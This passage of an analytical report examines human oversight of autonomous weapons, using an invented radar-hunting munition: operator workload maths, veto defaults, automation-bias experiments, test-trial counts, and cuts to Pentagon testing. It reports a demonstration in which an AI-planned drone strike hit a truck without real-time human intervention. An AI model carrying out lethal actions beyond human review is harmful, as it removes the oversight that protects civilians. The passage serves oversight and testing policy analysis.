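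Reductions in area and time multiply. The full box for two hours covers 800 square-kilometre-hours, while a box 10 km on each side for thirty minutes covers 50. If unexpected vehicles appeared evenly over the area and at random times, the munition would encounter a sixteenth as many in the smaller box. Real traffic keeps to roads and settlements, so the location of the box usually matters more than its size.

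None of these limits can adjust to something new inside the box. If a bus stops beside a radar, only the operator can prevent the attack, so the operator needs time to look.

### How many targets one operator can review

The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note describes trials from 2016 in which operators could handle up to four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. It also cites trials in which one person controlled a swarm of 80 or more drones shown on screen as a single object. Steering a swarm as one object is much easier than checking its targets one by one, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how many attacks a person can supervise.

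A simple calculation is more useful. All of these assumptions are invented:

- Thirty of the example munitions are searching. Together they declare targets at random, two a minute on average. Declaring a target means that the software has confirmed a match and committed the munition to dive.
- Impact follows 22 seconds after the declaration. At 50 metres per second, the munition is then 1.1 km from its target.
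- The radio link takes 2 seconds in total, to bring the alert to the operator and carry an abort back.
- One operator reviews one target at a time, and each review takes 20 seconds.

The link and the review together take up the full 22 seconds, so if the operator is busy when a munition declares a target, nobody will review that target in time.

The operator's load, *a*, is the rate of declarations multiplied by the time each review takes:

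*a* = 2 × 20/60 = 0.67

Let *f* be the share of time in which the operator is free. Reviews can start only when the operator is free, so they take up *a* × *f* of the time. The free and busy shares have to add up to one:

*f* + *af* = 1, so *f* = 1/(1 + *a*) = 60%

Because declarations arrive at random, the operator is free for only 60% of them and never reviews the other 40%, or *a*/(1 + *a*). In ten minutes, the group would declare about twenty targets, and about eight would go unreviewed.

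Average workload would not reveal this problem, because the operator is idle 60% of the time. The munition would also meet the 20-second review requirement, which applies to each declaration individually. The table therefore has a separate requirement for the share of declarations that nobody reviews.

To get that share below 5%, *a* has to be at most 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. With one operator and a 20-second review, this allows about one declaration every 6.3 minutes. The twenty declarations that took ten minutes would then take about two hours, and the operator would have nothing to review for 95% of that time, so boredom would become a problem.

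Extra operators, earlier warnings and faster reviews can also reduce the unreviewed share. The figures for extra operators come from a formula that telephone engineers use for blocked calls, and assume that software sends each declaration to a free operator. With earlier warnings or faster reviews, one target can wait while the operator finishes another. If every review takes the same time, the unreviewed share is 1 − 1/(*a* + *e*^(−*a*)).

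| Change from the original case | Share never reviewed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Munitions declare targets 20 seconds earlier | 15% |
| Two operators | 12% |
| One declaration every 6.3 minutes | 5% |
| Reviews take 10 seconds instead of 20 | 5% |
| Three operators | 3% |

Halving the review time is the riskiest solution, although it looks like the cheapest. It does no harm if better information lets operators decide faster, but if they just look less carefully, the munition meets the workload requirement only because the reviews have become worse. Testers should therefore measure how many false matches operators catch at the new speed.

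The calculation is probably optimistic, because radars don't switch on independently. An attack on one could prompt a whole air-defence network to start transmitting. If three munitions declare targets in the same second, a single operator can review only one, however low the average rate is. The contract should limit simultaneous declarations as well as the average rate.

The officer with forty approvals an hour has a load of exactly 1, since her reviews fill the whole hour. Unlike the munition's targets, hers may be able to wait, but if they arrive at random, a backlog will build up and she will have to spend less time on each.

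### What happens when nobody answers

The default setting determines whether the eight unreviewed declarations become attacks. Under "fire unless vetoed", the munitions attack anyway, so 40% of the attacks are unchecked. Under "hold unless approved", they break off and 40% of the targets are missed.

Suppose that two of the twenty declarations are false matches and that the operator catches every false match she reviews. Both assumptions are invented, and the one about the operator is generous. The average results would be:

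| Setting | False matches attacked | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2 | 0 |
| Fire unless vetoed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hold unless approved | 0 | 7.2 |

Holding is risky because a radar that survives may help to shoot down an aircraft. The better default depends on who might be near the target and how long the attacker can wait. A ship's gun defending against missiles has to fire unless someone stops it. The munition should hold wherever civilians could be near a radar. Firing by default could be reasonable over a desert that an officer has just checked, as long as the check remains valid.

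Jamming makes the choice more important. If the link fails completely, all twenty declarations become unchecked attacks under "fire unless vetoed", and none lead to attacks under "hold unless approved". The commander has to choose the setting before launch because nobody can change it afterwards.

Designers could let a munition circle until the operator is free. Holding would then only delay the attack on some of the 7.2 missed targets, although a radar might switch off in the meantime and the munition would use up flight time. These attacks would be semi-autonomous because the operator would select every target.

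The log should record which default was active and mark declarations that nobody reviewed. If it listed every attack under "fire unless vetoed" as "not vetoed", an investigator couldn't tell the ones an operator had checked from the eight that nobody had looked at.

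## How well people supervise automated systems in experiments

A contract can require that the munition's operator have 20 seconds and a clear view of the matched signal, but she may still miss a false match. The earlier figures for mistaken attacks hold only if she catches every false match she reviews, and experiments on people in similar roles give little reason to expect that.

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, such as approving an attack on a weather radar because the software labelled it military. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, such as aborting an attack on a real air-defence radar that the software identified correctly.

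### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators in 12 trials. Each trial showed them eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

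The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with half of the first answers, whether they were right or wrong. It told participants at the start that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs.

| | University sample, 135 people | Online sample, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
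| Identifications that participants reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first answer after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed with participants, they almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box disagreed with them, compared with 67.9% when an animated humanoid did. Designers therefore can't rely on a plain display to prevent overtrust.

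The term "overtrust" may be slightly unfair to the participants. They never learned which answers had been right, so they had no good way to tell that the robot's advice was random. In the online experiment, they rated its ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. If it had been that good, following it would often have been sensible. The experiments show how much damage bad advice can do when people can't check it, but not whether people would keep trusting the robot after seeing it fail.

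Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed were initially more confident in it than those who gave in (66% against 49% in the university sample). An officer who sees only a map symbol and the word "hostile" resembles the less confident participants, because nothing on her screen gives her a reason to disagree.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

People seem to do better when they can check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

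In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all the trials counted, and the public in 9.0%, but these shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

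Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression offers little support for the role of AI exposure, because after controlling for whether someone was at West Point, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicts who followed wrong advice. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, in one country instead of nine, and far more of them were men.

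The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups in taking advice remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The study's result on algorithm aversion is less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The study describes looking for advice that contradicted the first answer, but its count seems to include advice that agreed with it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 the study counted.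 Because the study defines following advice as switching to it, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

The same problem makes automation bias look milder than it was, because participants who were already wrong couldn't switch to the AI's wrong answer. This can be roughly corrected by assuming that first answers were right as often as they were during practice. When the AI disagreed with a correct first answer, cadets would have switched about 11% of the time (8.3/0.77) and the public about 35% (18.2/0.52). Both figures are well below the reversal rates in the drone experiments, perhaps because these participants could still see the aircraft on the screen, while the drone operators could no longer see the symbol.

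### How experience changes trust

The full survey of 9,000 people suggests that knowing a little about AI can make people more likely to switch their answer after AI advice than knowing very little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand.

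Switching isn't necessarily an error, though, since half the advice was right. Experts who switched less might have had better judgment or might just have been stubborn. One result favours better judgment, because among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Experience with a particular machine can also raise or lower people's trust in it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after seeing it fail. Long success leads to too much trust instead. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

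This makes software improvements less valuable than they look. In an invented example, one version of the munition's software is wrong in 10% of its matches and the operator catches 70% of the mistakes, so 3% of matches lead to mistaken attacks. A better version is wrong in only 2%, but the operator has come to expect it to be right and catches only 20% of the mistakes, which leaves 1.6%. The software's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the rate of mistaken attacks has fallen by only about half.

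### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Divided attention is a large part of why people supervise automation poorly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. An operator who has to answer radio messages while a munition searches for targets will probably neglect the munition, because it usually needs no action from her.

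People who only monitor a system also lose track of the situation. Users of a highly automated aid can perform worse once they have to take over, because they haven't been making the decisions that keep their understanding up to date. An operator may watch the munition's screen for ninety minutes and still not know which road the buses use.

Time pressure should make this worse, because accepting a recommendation is quicker than checking it. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to test this, in which people matched missiles to missions and the time requirements changed towards the end. Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers indirect evidence. In its harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice, but these rounds also hid more of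 the aircraft, so time may not have been the cause. The increase was slightly larger (4.1 points) when the advice supposedly came from a human, so people who are unsure may simply want help from any source.

Mary Cummings, one of Boussemart's co-authors, had found signs of the problem while studying the control screen for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. She mapped the operator's decisions to identify where automation would help and where designers should avoid it. She reported that a test of a simple prototype aid then revealed a potential for automation bias. In a later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argued that such aids also raise questions of accountability that their designers often fail to recognise. The article makes an argument about design and doesn't measure how responsible operators feel.

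How people combine a machine's advice with their own opinion may also matter. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people simply average the two. Averaging would help explain why the same person can trust machines both too much and too little, because it gives a very good adviser less weight than it deserves and a very bad one more.

People may also trust a machine's moral judgment less than its perception. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that participants often questioned whether an AI adviser understood morality. One wrote that it "only sees the end goal". None of those who received the robot's advice described following it blindly, although people aren't always aware of what influenced them.

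This wariness may give little protection in targeting, because the machine's advice usually looks like a fact. An officer who accepts software's labeling of a vehicle as "hostile" has accepted most of the case for attacking it, even though the label expresses no moral opinion. Participants in the drone experiments mostly followed the robot's identification when they decided whether to fire.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

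Supporters of human review often assume that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

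The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction. A positive number means the pair did better.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
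| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews, and the pair about 69%. For the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to ignore the AI.

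These results weaken the argument that human approval improves accuracy. As target-recognition software improves, it will probably outperform operators at more tasks, and human review could then reduce overall accuracy. However, results varied widely around the averages, and most of the experiments did not involve weapons.

An accuracy score also counts all errors equally, which a commander wouldn't do. Suppose again that the munitions declare twenty targets, two of them false matches. Without review, 90% of their decisions are right. An operator who must approve each attack rejects one of the false matches but also rejects two real targets by mistake. Now 17 of the 20 decisions are right, or 85%, so the pair is less accurate than the software alone. But the pair has attacked one wrong object instead of two, and near a town that would usually justify missing two radars.

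The meta-analysis also can't settle the legal and moral arguments for human control. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right test may be to compare the human-AI pair with the person alone. On that test, the average result favours giving operators an AI aid.

### What students and simulated stakes can't show

Holbrook's participants took the simulation fairly seriously. They were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even on a screen. But they had no reason to fear that holding fire would get their friends killed, and a safe experiment can't easily reproduce that fear. In a war, the fear of sparing a real air-defence radar could make an operator more willing to accept a doubtful match, or it could make her check more carefully.

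Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble military target identification and wasn't particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers, police and medics. The West Point study is closer to military conditions, but its participants were cadets who had not yet become officers. No superior was waiting for them to approve forty targets an hour, and they hadn't worked with the same software for months. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests of non-commissioned officers and of people later in their careers.

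The experiments also gave wrong advice about half the time in both the aircraft and the drone tasks, far more often than a usable weapon should. This gives researchers enough errors to count, but it can't show how attention drifts when only one match in two hundred is false. Finding that out would take thousands of trials or many long shifts. Real operators might do worse because they are used to correct matches, or better because they know which radars the library misidentifies.

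Neither task tested what happens when the software misses something and gives no alert. The advice also came from a script that gave only short answers, so the results may not apply to a language model that can argue for a target and reply to objections.

### What helps people catch mistakes

Official policies mention training more often than any other remedy, but the evidence on it is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging but don't show how much training contributed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which affected experts and teams as well. The two findings are compatible, since the cadets still followed some wrong advice. Practice with software that sometimes fails seems more promising than classroom warnings, given how people respond to aids that are always accurate.

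Telling people how reliable a machine is can change their behaviour. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The young civilians hardly reacted. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one. Operators who respond to such labels are well calibrated only to the extent that the labels are accurate. A manufacturer that exaggerated its testing could probably increase operators' reliance on a weapon without improving it.

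Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing a system's confidence in each answer, or explaining the answer, made no significant difference on average to how well human-machine pairs performed compared with the better partner alone. Showing an operator why the munition matched a signal may still be worthwhile, because investigators may need the explanation and a particular design may work. But a buyer shouldn't assume that a confidence score or a written explanation will improve the operator's review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the output independently.

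Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiments judged first and rated their confidence, and still followed the advice in most disagreements. Judging first may help, but only if the person can look at the evidence again. An operator could study the video and the map before the screen showed the munition's match, although this would take some of her 20 seconds.

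Another option is to give the person and the machine different parts of the task. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between them beforehand. Those pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative. Dividing the task still suits the example munition. Its software is probably better than a person at comparing radar signals, but it can't detect a bus. If the operator has video, she could leave the signal to the software and look for people near the radar.

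## Testing the weapon and its operators together

Good software and an attentive operator can still make a poor team, so testers have to measure how often the two together attack the wrong object. The software's score alone is a weak guide to that error rate, because the score depends on the mix of signals in the test.

Suppose the example munition's software recognises 95% of military radars and mistakes 1% of civilian radars for military ones. In a laboratory test with 1,000 recordings of each, it would declare 960 targets, of which 950, or 99%, would be real. If the munition then used the same software to search a stretch of coast with two military radars and 40 fishing boats, each with a navigation radar, it would declare an average of 1.9 real targets and 0.4 false ones, so about 17% of its declarations would be wrong. An operator who expected 99% to be right, as in the laboratory, would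 trust it far too much.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that a system's technical measures may not correlate with its performance in operations. Armed forces therefore do two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check a weapon against its specifications. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that in operational testing, troops use the weapon under realistic conditions to find out whether it will be useful in combat.

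### From the simulator to the range

Testers start by writing down the conditions of use: the terrain, the civilian transmitters nearby, the enemy's jammers, the number of munitions per operator and the length of a shift. This is difficult. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as one of the main problems that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent or untestable.

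Simulation comes next because it is cheap. Testers can replay recorded signals thousands of times to find the combinations that cause the most trouble, and save live flights for those.

The live trials need ordinary crews who have had only the standard training, because the manufacturer's own experts know the weapon too well to stand in for them. Some trials should take place at the end of a night shift, while the crew also has radio messages to answer. The munition can carry an inert warhead or break off its attack just before impact.

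A separate team then plays the enemy by jamming the link, imitating military radars and putting a transmitter beside a mock clinic. The team should choose its own tricks, because a manufacturer who knows them in advance can prepare the software for exactly those.

Testers also plant faults, for instance by making the software label a weather radar as military, and record whether the operator intervenes in time. The faults have to be rare, or operators will expect them. If testers plant a fault in one of every 50 identifications, they need 5,000 identifications to collect 100 faults. Spreading these identifications over months of routine simulator training is probably the only practical way to collect that many.

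The results should set the limits on use. If operators catch nearly every false match with one munition in the air but miss half with three, the commander shouldn't assign three to one operator. After a change to the software or the signal library, testers have to determine which results still hold.

### How many trials are enough

Let *p* be the chance that a trial fails and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make another more or less likely to fail, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

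(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 299 trials. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% would have a slightly less than 5% chance of completing all 299 without a failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
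| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that allows no failures can reject good weapons. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% claim requires, would fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. If testers plan 473 trials and allow one failure, the same weapon passes 92% of the time.

Testers have to choose the plan before they begin. If they run 299 trials, see one failure and only then extend the test to 473, a weapon with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

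The larger problem is that each materially different condition needs its own evidence. Three kinds of terrain, with and without jamming, by day and by night, make 12 conditions. At 299 trials each, they would take 3,588 trials without a failure. If testers spread only 299 trials over all 12, each condition would get about 25. A weapon that failed one time in 20 in one of those conditions would have a 28% chance of completing 25 trials there without a failure.

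Real programmes seem to work with smaller numbers. British defence companies developed a swarm of eight drones in four months, and the American company Applied Intuition has made more than 200 test flights, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. Even 200 perfect flights with the same software under the same conditions would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%. Developers presumably changed the software during those months, so the flights are weaker evidence than that. An operator has to authorise the swarm's attacks, which reduces the risk but means the operators need testing too.

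### Why combat breaks the assumptions

These calculations assume that later use resembles the trials, but an enemy will try to make it different. If a decoy fools the munition every time, the enemy will use it as often as possible. The 299 clean trials would not have revealed this weakness unless at least one of them included a similar decoy.

Failures in combat also come in groups. A dozen munitions with the same library will all misread the same unfamiliar weather radar, so the average failure rate can be low even if every munition fails on a particular day. Tests can be misleading for the same reason, because flying the munition past one weather radar 299 times teaches testers very little about how it will respond to others.

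Simulation helps test rare and dangerous combinations of events, such as a lost link, a decoy and an approaching bus in the same minute. But more runs only give a more precise estimate of what happens inside the simulation. If its designers don't know that a certain fishing-boat radar resembles a military one, none of the runs will include the weapon confusing the two.

A good way to check the simulation is to use it to predict the results of live flights before they take place. If it predicts that 5% of aborts will fail but 15% do, testers shouldn't rely on its other figures for aborts. They should be especially wary of simulated operators, because scripts don't get bored or frightened. Putting real operators at simulated screens is a better compromise.

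### A test plan for the example munition

This plan covers the version of the munition that reports each match to the operator and attacks unless the operator vetoes it. It tests one munition per operator, over open desert, under the jamming the army expects. The pass marks are invented.

| Subject | Trial | Pass mark | What a pass supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | The munition passes a civilian or other unlisted transmitter | At most 1 false declaration in 473 encounters | It declares fewer than 1% of them as targets |
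| Missed targets | The munition passes a listed military radar | At most 13 misses in 100 encounters | It finds at least 80% |
| Operator's review | Testers plant a false match during an ordinary shift | At least 87 timely abort orders in 100 | Operators catch at least 80% |
| Successful aborts | An operator orders an abort under jamming | At most 1 failure in 93 orders | At least 95% stop the attack |

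The test includes a pass mark for missed targets because a munition that never attacked anything would meet the pass mark for wrong targets. The 100 planted matches should be spread across many operators, since giving 25 each to four people would mostly measure how those four perform.

A weapon and crew that only just met these standards would stop 76% of false matches (80% × 95%). The other 24% would become attacks, so the munition would attack about 0.24% of the unlisted transmitters it passed (1% × 24%). Testing for that rate directly would take 1,247 trials without a failure, while the three separate tests take 666.

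The saving assumes that operators catch the software's own mistakes as often as planted ones. This is doubtful, because something like a civilian weather radar on a green truck might fool both the software and the operator. Testers should therefore plant mistakes that the software has actually made. Each of the three results also has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so confidence in the combined claim could be as low as 85%.

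For decoys, a percentage is nearly meaningless because the enemy decides how often to use them. A better test would give a team with the enemy's likely equipment two weeks to fool the munition. If a trick still works at the end, the commander shouldn't use the munition near hospitals or other protected sites.

The four tests require 766 trials for a single condition, but many of them are cheap because a crewed aircraft carrying only the munition's receiver could pass dozens of transmitters on one flight. Approval would at first cover only deserts, and an army that wanted to use the munition over farmland would have to repeat the trials there.

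After a software update, engineers could replay every recorded signal overnight to check for new mistakes. If the update changes the screen or the software's accuracy, the trials with operators need repeating too, because people check software less carefully once it rarely makes mistakes. Adding one radar to the library mainly requires tests against civilian transmitters with similar signals.

### Current American guidance

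The most detailed binding rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Many of them fit the plan above:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.
- They must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly.
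- Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data.
- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and identifying changes that may require further testing.

The manual sets no failure rates or numbers of trials, so each programme has to choose its own. It also doesn't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them aren't mature.

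Companies are already building weapons with such software. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs reports on a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, and one of the drones then destroyed an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs such experiments to stay competitive but points out that the reliability of these models is hard to verify. Scout AI expects at least another year of development. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests of such a weapon, but the manual provides no procedure for testing the models that run it.

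The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is advisory and covers earlier, developmental testing. It recommends adversarial testing and "runtime assurance", a separate safeguard that monitors the software during operation. The Department of Defense concedes that its measures for human-machine teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, such as the software that proposes forty targets an hour to an officer, but the manual's rules for AI-enabled systems probably cover that software.

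### Cuts to the operational test office

The services run most operational tests themselves. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

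Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He argued that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

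The table combines figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) with the budget figures in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 | $112.4 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

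The size of the staff cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94 staff, while the letter gives 126 civilian positions. By GAO's figures, the office's programmes per civilian position rose from 3.0 to 5.8 and then fell to 3.8, but that partial recovery does not account for the lost contractors.

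Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. These staff have an interest in getting more colleagues, but the loss of expertise is hard to dispute. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintained that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. By the end of July, its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office, so the public had less evidence for judging that claim.

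The fiscal 2027 figure is a request, and Congress can provide more. But the office does not oversee some weapons, whatever its budget. The middle tier of acquisition is the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and in February 2026 only 15 of its roughly 110 projects were on the oversight list. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. A small, cheap weapon like the example munition could easily be among the projects the office does not examine.

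### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, took leave to run it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent reports that they plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create the command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its budget powers may require legislation, according to the National Law Review.

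West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter to industry that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." MeriTalk adds that they want to move decisions and funding closer to front-line units. They also promised that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony* reports that Hegseth had called in his speech for testing the systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

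This is a way of choosing between products but doesn't replace a safety test. The published accounts mention no exemption from senior review or from the directive's testing rules. But the National Law Review expects a joint task force to handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. Because the task force would also have to get the weapons into use, it would have a reason to pass them. The Senate's proposed robotics command would have the same conflict, since it would get its own authority over operational tests. Congress made the existing test office independent to avoid this conflict.

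### Learning by fielding

The case for learning in combat, like the case for faster reviews, starts from how quickly drones change. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new technology can overtake a drone before its procurement is complete. Ryan wants armed forces to develop weapons with the troops who use them, as Ukraine does, because those troops face real deception and fear, which no test range can supply.

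The mistakes that matter most are hard to detect in combat. A destroyed air-defence radar is easy to notice because the enemy stops transmitting, but a destroyed weather radar may look exactly the same from a distance. Suppose that 1% of strikes hit the wrong object and investigators confirm one in five of these errors. On average, the first confirmed error would come after 500 strikes, when the munition would have hit about five wrong objects. By then, a competition that counts destroyed targets would have rated the munition a success, and the army might have bought thousands more.

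Civilians near the front would also bear much of the cost of these lessons without having agreed to it.

CNAS recommends adapting test-safety rules to autonomous systems, because a failed test of an uncrewed weapon endangers lives in a different way from a failed test of a crewed aircraft. Testers could then try riskier manoeuvres and crash more prototypes, which could save some time without experimenting on people.

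The munition could also fly over the real front with an inert warhead and report what it would have attacked, while analysts checked each match against other intelligence. If ten flights a day each passed five unlisted transmitters, testers would reach 473 encounters within ten days, under real jamming. They would learn less about decoys, since an enemy that realised the munitions were harmless might save its best decoys.

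## What the record of weapons in use shows

Armed forces have used highly automated weapons in combat for decades. Two failures, by an American warship in 1988 and by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, led to official inquiries detailed enough to distinguish machine faults from crew errors. Evidence about later cases comes mostly from leaks, manufacturers' claims or a few sentences in a report.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

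On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed everyone on board, about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew, but it didn't identify their types. The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire.

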